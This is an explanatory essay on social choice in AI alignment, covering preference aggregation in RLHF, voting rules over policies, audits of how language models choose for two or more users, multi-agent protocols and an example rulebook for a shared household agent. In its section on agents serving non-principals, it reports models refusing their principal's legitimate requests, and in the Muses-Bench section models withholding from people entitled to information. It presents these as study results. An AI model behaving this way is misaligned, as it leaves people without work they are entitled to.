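A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much. Suppose that for all three annotators in one group, the reward for *y* is 0.41 higher than for *z*. In another group, the reward for *y* is 2.2 higher for two annotators, while the reward for *z* is 9.2 higher for the third. If they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, both groups pick *y* 60% of the time. Yet the average reward is higher for *y* in the first group and for *z* in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons and only two annotators and two answers.

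A method might still get close to the best average reward. Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average reward to the trained model's average reward. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang for rewards between 0 and 1. An annotator who rates *y* above *z* by *d* chooses *y* with probability σ(*ηd*), so a larger *η* means more consistent choices.

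Without the penalty for moving away from the base model, standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about *η* and at most of the order of *η*² when *η* is large. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about *η*/2. More consistent annotators make the problem worse because a nearly certain choice looks the same whether the person cares a little or a lot. These are worst-case bounds and don't measure how much welfare a typical chatbot loses.

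### Error or disagreement

The objections so far depend on annotators wanting different things. If they all want the same thing and sometimes misjudge it, averaging their judgments is the right response. When the Bradley-Terry model describes those mistakes correctly, the fitted rewards approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Even in the five-voter example, b would then be the best estimate of the right choice based on the votes. This is a good defence of RLHF for questions such as whether a program runs or a summary is accurate, and Halpern and colleagues accept that such methods have worked well where evaluators largely agree.

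A 60–40 split could come from error or from a difference in values. One way to test which is to show the same annotators the same pair again after they have forgotten it. If everyone picks *y* with probability 0.6, independently each time, a person's two choices match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If 60% firmly prefer *y* and 40% firmly prefer *z*, the choices always match.

Annotators who give the same answer each time can still be mistaken, since someone who misread the instructions may misread them again. To check for this, the developer could show annotators a reliable source or let them discuss the question. If they then agree, their disagreement was probably about facts. If they still disagree, and the same people also side together on related questions, they more likely differ in values.

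This evidence requires more than one comparison per person. If each person makes only one, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. The developer must record who gave which label, even if the final rule is anonymous.

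### Training without a single scale

If the disagreement is about values, the developer can use a different aggregation rule. Nash learning from human feedback estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, instead of scoring answers on a single reward scale. It then trains the model so that people prefer its answers as often as possible to those of the strongest competing model. For one prompt with a finite list of answers, and no penalty for diverging from the base model, the result is a maximal lottery. In the colour experiment, a method of this kind chose the majority's favourite almost every time, and when preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time.

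Nash learning also achieves the best possible distortion, about *η*/2. But it lets a bare majority win every time, so the model in the five-voter example always gives answer a, which two people rank last. When there is a cycle, two users who ask the same question can get different answers. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can.

The developer can instead train several models, or one model with several reward functions, for different groups of annotators. Users could then pick a model, see several answers side by side, or get an answer from a model drawn at random. If each model's chance of being drawn matches its group's share of the annotators, this works like random dictatorship, and in the example it would choose option a 60% of the time and option b 40%. Separate models need enough data from each group, and matching answers too closely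 to people's views may reinforce what they already believe. Separate models also don't help when everyone must live with the same decision.

One way to choose a shared answer is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This protects minorities from a large majority, but it requires the groups' rewards to be comparable. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits the comparisons equally well but can change which group counts as worst off.

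Another way to protect the groups is to maximise the product of their utilities. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests this on a toy problem in which a model writes a four-word statement, choosing each word from three options. When the model maximised the product, no group could do better by using its share of the decision alone, however polarised people's preferences were. When the model maximised the sum instead, a group could easily do better alone if preferences were polarised.

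### Vetoes over whole policies

A policy is a complete plan for what an AI system does in every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to policies without comparing different people's rewards. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies form a geometric shape, and its volume replaces the number of options in an ordinary vote.

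The proportional veto then applies to shares of the volume. Five people, for example, take turns as the siblings did, each cutting away slightly less than a fifth of the original volume. The system then chooses the remaining policy with the highest total reward. It puts people's rewards on a common scale only for this last choice.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider a rule for choosing a policy that everyone ranks as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone considers at least as good as 1/*e*, or about 37%, of all policies by volume. The policy at the shape's centre of mass meets this standard, though a better one often exists.

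A simulation tested several rules, though not the veto. It had five warehouses where accidents could happen and an inspector who could visit one at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and some stated their losses in larger units than others. The table gives the Gini index of the results, in which 0 means perfect equality.

| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 |
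| Highest reward for the worst-off person | 0.29 |
| Borda over policies | 0.02 |
| Highest guaranteed rank for everyone | 0.02 |

The first two rules depend on the units people use, and maximising the total almost ignored one person. In a second test, with ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses, helping the worst-off gave slightly less equal results than maximising the total.

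The method takes each person's reward function as given. The simulation had only 243 possible states, whereas the number of possible conversations with a chatbot is practically unlimited. Some of the rules are hard to compute exactly even for small systems. The veto depends on volume, so listing the same action twice under different names could change how much of the shape each policy occupies.

### Which answers to rule out, and who decides

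Developers must also decide which answers a model should never give. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) calls this collective consent. Each person says how much they like every option and which ones they find acceptable, and a rule then selects any number of options to permit.

They give three reasons to exclude an answer: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better answer exists. For the second, they adapt the proportional veto so that nobody can help block an answer they accept. With five annotators and ten answers, two annotators can block an answer if they both reject it and both prefer the same seven answers to it.

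This veto always leaves at least one answer, but a simple threshold, such as acceptance by half the annotators, may leave none. The model then needs a default, such as declining to answer. Dong and colleagues also propose a version that makes it harder for a group to block answers that many people accept. They tested such rules on five data sets, including political elections and ethical judgments about AI. Rules that could violate one of the three principles in theory also violated it on the real data.

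Annotators have no say over much of what shapes the model. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that everyone a system affects should have some control over its development, including whether to build it, what data to train it on, how to label the data and what goals to set. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. Their paper provides a framework for analysing these decisions but does not test a procedure with real stakeholders.

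## AI agents that serve several people at once

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI assistant and ask it to choose a restaurant. Ben loves one place that Ana can barely stand, and both quite like another. They have equal standing, and neither has told the assistant how to combine their wishes. Its developer may have trained it on the judgments of thousands of people, but that training doesn't settle how much weight to give Ana's wishes and Ben's.

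In an audit published in August 2026, Du gave problems like this to the language models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each problem listed two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. Half of the 2,000 problems used random ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half used film ratings from MovieLens, a public database, for pairs of people who had rated the same five films. In 1,200 of the problems, the option with the highest sum of ratings differed from the option with the highest minimum rating.

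Each model answered every problem under three prompts, for a total of 18,000 responses. One prompt asked only for a recommendation. Another told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches gave different answers. The third authorised the model to pick a reasonable approach and explain it briefly. The table shows how often each model named a single option when the two rules disagreed.

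| Who chooses the rule | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt leaves it open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The near-zero figures are less impressive than they look, because the prompt had told the models to ask. Their questions were still helpful. In almost every case, the models explained which option each approach would select, then asked which approach to use. When both people had the same favourite, which left little to ask about, GPT recommended it every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%.

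The models differed in a harder case, where the two people had different favourites but the sum and the minimum selected the same option. When the choice of rule was reserved for the users, Claude still recommended an option 65.3% of the time, Qwen 20.3% and GPT 1.0%. GPT's low rate is defensible, because another reasonable rule might select a different option.

The model should ask both people which rule to use, preferably before either has seen the ratings. In the earlier example from this audit, with options A to E, the two people appear as "You" and "Other". Choosing the highest sum favours "Other", while choosing the highest minimum selects an option that both rate equally. If the model asks only "You", that person can see which rule suits them and choose it.

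### The same ratings, different dinners

When the models did choose, they differed in how often they picked the option with the highest sum, as the table shows. Nearly all their other choices matched the option with the highest minimum.

| Ratings and prompt | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, rule left open | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, model chooses the rule | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
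| Film ratings, rule left open | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model chooses the rule | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Ana and Ben's dinner may therefore depend on which company's assistant they use. When Du told the models which rule to apply, they applied it correctly in all 1,500 tests, so an inability to do the sums doesn't explain the difference.

Asking again can also change the answer. On 250 of the problems, an identical prompt produced a different choice 8.0% of the time for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. Suppose a model ignored the ratings and picked the highest sum with a fixed probability each time. At the rates in the top row of the table, Claude and Qwen would change their choice in about half of the reruns. They changed far less often, so something in the ratings guides them, though neither rule alone describes it. GPT would change about 9% of the time, so its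 departures from the sum may be mostly noise. (The comparison is rough, because Du used a separate prompt for the reruns.)

The audit covers only cases with two people, five options, explicit ratings and a single exchange. Real users rarely rate restaurants from 0 to 10 when choosing one together, and a group of four might discuss the options. The film ratings came from people who were not choosing a film together. Du also notes that the prompt authorising the model to choose asked for an explanation, which may have affected the choice.

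### When the users have ranks

An office assistant often serves people of unequal standing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has only one "user" role. Developers therefore put everyone's messages in that role, with the sender's name in front of each, and the model must keep track of who wants what.

In one formulation, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, while obeying rules about rank and confidential information. This formulation does not specify how to set the weights.

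Muses-Bench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, specifies how much weight each person gets. It gives 26 models three tasks with simulated office workers. In the first, the workers give conflicting instructions, and the model must follow those with the highest authority. In the second, the model may share confidential information only with people on a list. In the third, the model schedules a meeting. Everyone has equal weight, but each required participant must be free, which gives each of them a veto over every time slot. Yang and colleagues say they test obedience to a given policy and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

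Nearly all the models carried out workers' instructions less accurately when those instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible instructions to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. In the confidentiality task, some models kept secrets mainly by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but only 60.4% for serving people entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for service, at 84.1%, but its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% by the tenth.

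Scheduling was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Its success rate was 85.2% when participants gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for some of it. In a further experiment with four other models, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everyone from the same calendars. The difficulty apparently came more from dealing with several people than from finding a free slot. Some caution is needed with the exact rates because another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

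Writing the ranking out more clearly doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of everyone's identity and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two were within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when the person with the highest authority had a junior job title, even though the prompt explained that titles didn't determine authority.

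### What the developers' rules settle

AI companies rank the sources of their models' instructions too. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and instructions from users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls those its model Claude acts for "principals". It generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), and then to users. But it says this is "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some protections that operators can't remove.

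Such a ranking can settle a conflict between a travel company and its customer, but it puts neither Ana nor Ben first, because both are users. OpenAI also tells its models that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. This works well when one person changes her mind. But if Ana and Ben share a conversation and the assistant applies the rule literally, whoever types last gets their choice of restaurant, which gives both a reason to keep typing.

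Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. "Choose somewhere for us" is ambiguous if Ana and Ben want different things, even if each person's wishes are clear. Under both companies' rules, a developer's or operator's instructions normally take priority over users' requests, so the maker of an app for families could also settle the matter in advance by including a voting rule.

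An AI agent may deal with people who are not its principals. When Claude translates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks of this kind, such as selling a car for an owner who wants to keep her lowest price secret. Nine models failed the person they represented in less than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's legitimate requests.

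An agent that serves several people may also have clients who want to keep secrets from each other. If Ben tells the siblings' agent the lowest payment he would accept for agreeing to a sale, the agent shouldn't tell Ana the figure, even though she is also its client.

### Arbiters, votes and negotiation

Each sibling could instead have their own agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol, or common set of messages and rules, for agents whose owners have no authority over one another. Each agent announces what it plans to change before it begins. A coordinating program compares the plans and reports any overlap, and the agents can then accept or dispute one another's positions. If they can't agree, they can take it to an arbiter named under rules the parties accepted beforehand. The program rejects rulings from anyone without the authority to make them.

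If no ruling arrives in time, the program freezes the disputed matter and lets other work continue. This is better than a general deadlock because the representative cannot act on only the disputed subject. But a freeze is still a default outcome, and it can favour one side. In one MPAC setting, agents need permission before they change anything, so a freeze preserves the old state. In the other, agents make changes first and report them afterwards, so a freeze can preserve the change that caused the dispute and reward the agent that acted first.

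Qian and colleagues timed three agents reviewing connected pieces of software. The job took 132 seconds when the agents worked one after another with human-style mediation, and 27 seconds when they worked in parallel under MPAC. This was a single run, and it did not measure whether the decisions were fair. In a separate demonstration, the arbiter was another language model. An arbiter can break any deadlock, but the parties still have to decide what it should do when their claims are equally good.

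Agents can also negotiate in ordinary language or submit rankings to a vote. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for services such as travel recommendations, where tourists, hotels and local residents might each have an agent. When language models negotiate, the agent that speaks first or argues most fluently can gain an advantage, and the group may settle on a wrong answer. The paper therefore proposes voting rules such as Borda and ranked pairs, which let people trace how each ranking affected the result. It also proposes hiding each agent's preferences from the others, which makes tactical voting harder but doesn't prevent it.

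They have not yet tested this design. They cite one earlier comparison, by Uchoa and colleagues, which used only one voting rule. In it, mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to raise total benefit.

Unlike a vote, negotiation can add an option to the list. For example, Ana might accept Ben's restaurant tonight if she chooses next week. A sensible approach is to let the agents negotiate over what the options are and then vote if more than one remains.

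### Panels of models

A developer can also put the same question to several copies of a model and combine the answers. The copies act as judges with no stake in the result, so the developer has no duty to treat them equally and can give more weight to a reliable one.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, studied when combining the outputs of several copies of a model can produce a result that no single copy would produce under any prompt available to the developer. In their mathematical model, the combination must do at least one of three things: go beyond the model's capabilities, cover more features than its parts, or escape a constraint that limits each part. Merging reading lists from copies prompted on different topics could produce such a result. A majority vote can't, because at least one copy has already given the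 winning answer, though voting can make a good answer more likely.

How much more likely depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy is right with probability 0.9 on the 80% of questions that are straightforward and 0.3 on the 20% that contain a trap, so it is right 78% of the time overall. The copies' errors are independent within each kind of question, but the copies tend to fail together because each is more likely to be wrong when there is a trap. The table compares these copies with ones that are independently right 78% of the time on every question.

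| Copies voting | Fully independent errors | Shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 97.1% | 81.9% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% |

With shared traps, a panel of five is slightly better than a panel of three, but larger panels get worse. They become almost certain to answer the straightforward questions correctly, but also to fall into the traps. Adding a different model, or a person who checks the source, may help more than adding 96 more copies of the same model.

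A panel of four can tie on a yes-or-no question, and the developer could settle the tie by tossing a coin, accepting a default or asking someone else. In this example, a tie is a sign that the question may be a trap, which a coin toss would ignore. Four copies split evenly on about 5% of straightforward questions and 26% of traps, so a tie raises the chance that the question is a trap from 20% to 58%. If the developer sends ties to a person, that person gets about 9% of all questions, and the panel answers about 85% of the others correctly.

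### Why a fourth machine may not help

Engineers use majorities to keep a computer service running when machines fail. Several machines store the same record, and a change takes effect only when more than half of them accept it. Broken machines still count toward the total. Any two majorities share at least one machine, which would detect the conflict if two groups tried to approve contradictory changes.

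A service running on three machines needs two of them to accept each change, so it survives one failure. With four machines it needs three acceptances, so it still survives only one. If two of the four stop responding, the other two can't detect whether those two have failed or are still working but cut off by a network fault. If both pairs carried on, they might accept different changes, so the service is designed to stop instead. In general, a service on *n* machines survives ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ failures, where the brackets mean "round down".

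The fourth machine even makes a stoppage more likely, because one more machine can break. If each machine is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, three machines are without a working majority about 0.03% of the time, and four machines about 0.06%.

A fourth machine does help if a faulty machine might send false messages rather than just stop replying. If the service must survive *f* faulty machines out of *n*, it can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, since the faulty ones may never answer. Two groups of that size may share only *n* − 2*f* machines. At least one of those must be working correctly, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. Surviving one machine that sends false messages therefore takes at least four machines.

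Replication of this kind would suit MPAC, whose current versions run on a single coordinating program. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that everything stops if that program fails, and they assume in their protocol that it behaves honestly.

### A specification for four siblings

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev want one AI agent to manage the house. They can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on its instructions before anyone knows which side of a dispute they will be on. The specification below, including the amounts of money, is only an example.

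The four siblings are the agent's only principals, and each has one vote. The agent accepts a vote only from that sibling's own account, so a message from Ben that "Ana agrees" doesn't count as Ana's vote. The agent deals honestly with buyers, tenants and builders, but it doesn't tell them the siblings' lowest price, and it treats any instructions in their emails as information.

**Which rule applies, and what a tie does.** The rule depends on the decision.

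| Decision | What it takes | If the siblings tie or don't reply |
|---|---|---|
| A repair costing up to £200 | A request from any sibling | No vote is necessary |
| A larger repair or purchase | Three yeses | The agent spends nothing |
| Renewing the insurance | Nothing, unless three siblings object | The agent renews it |
| Two options with no status quo, such as slate or tiles | More votes than the other option | The siblings draw lots |
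| A sale or a loan secured on the house | Four yeses | The house stays unsold or the loan untaken |
| A change to these rules | Four yeses | The rules stay as they are |

Small repairs have a combined limit of £500 a month, so nobody can get a new kitchen by splitting it into 25 small jobs. If two of the four siblings make conflicting requests, such as white paint and blue paint, the agent asks all four to choose between the two by vote.

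Each sibling ranks three options, and the agent asks them to shorten any longer list to three first. An option drops out if at least three of the four siblings prefer the same alternative to it. Majorities of this size can't form a cycle over three options, so at least one option always survives. If several survive, the siblings draw lots on a video call. They don't leave the draw to the agent, because a language model's answers can vary without giving each option an equal chance.

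Each sibling can veto a sale, a loan secured on the house or a change to the rules, because those are hard to reverse. Nobody can veto repairs or insurance, because doing nothing can cause damage. The agent must stop anyone from using a ranked vote to get round a veto. Before a ranked vote on whether to sell, let or wait, it asks whether all four siblings would accept a sale, and removes that option if any of them wouldn't.

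The agent asks all four siblings when the table doesn't cover a request, when a reply is unclear or when two decisions conflict, such as approving a tenant from June and promising a buyer an empty house in July. It sends everyone the same question separately, states the deadline and the default, and hides the votes until the deadline passes. An ordinary program counts the votes, and the agent reports who voted for what. It doesn't ask again just because someone dislikes the result.

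If the siblings disagree about which line of the table applies, the agent pauses that matter and asks their solicitor, whom they have named as arbiter. She can interpret the rules but can't decide whether to sell. If a pipe bursts, the agent may spend up to £500 to stop the damage without waiting for anyone, and it tells all four siblings at once.

If the siblings split two against two over the offer that lapses on Friday, the agent tells the buyer that they haven't accepted. It would do the same if only Carla objected. If Ana then offers the others a larger share of the price, the agent relays her offer to them without revealing how much more she would pay.

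The specification still doesn't cover what happens to a vote when its holder dies. If Dev dies and leaves his share to his two daughters, the rules would still assign the vote to him and give his daughters none. The siblings couldn't then change the rules, because a change requires four yes votes, including his. They should decide now whether his daughters would share his vote and, if so, what happens when the daughters disagree.
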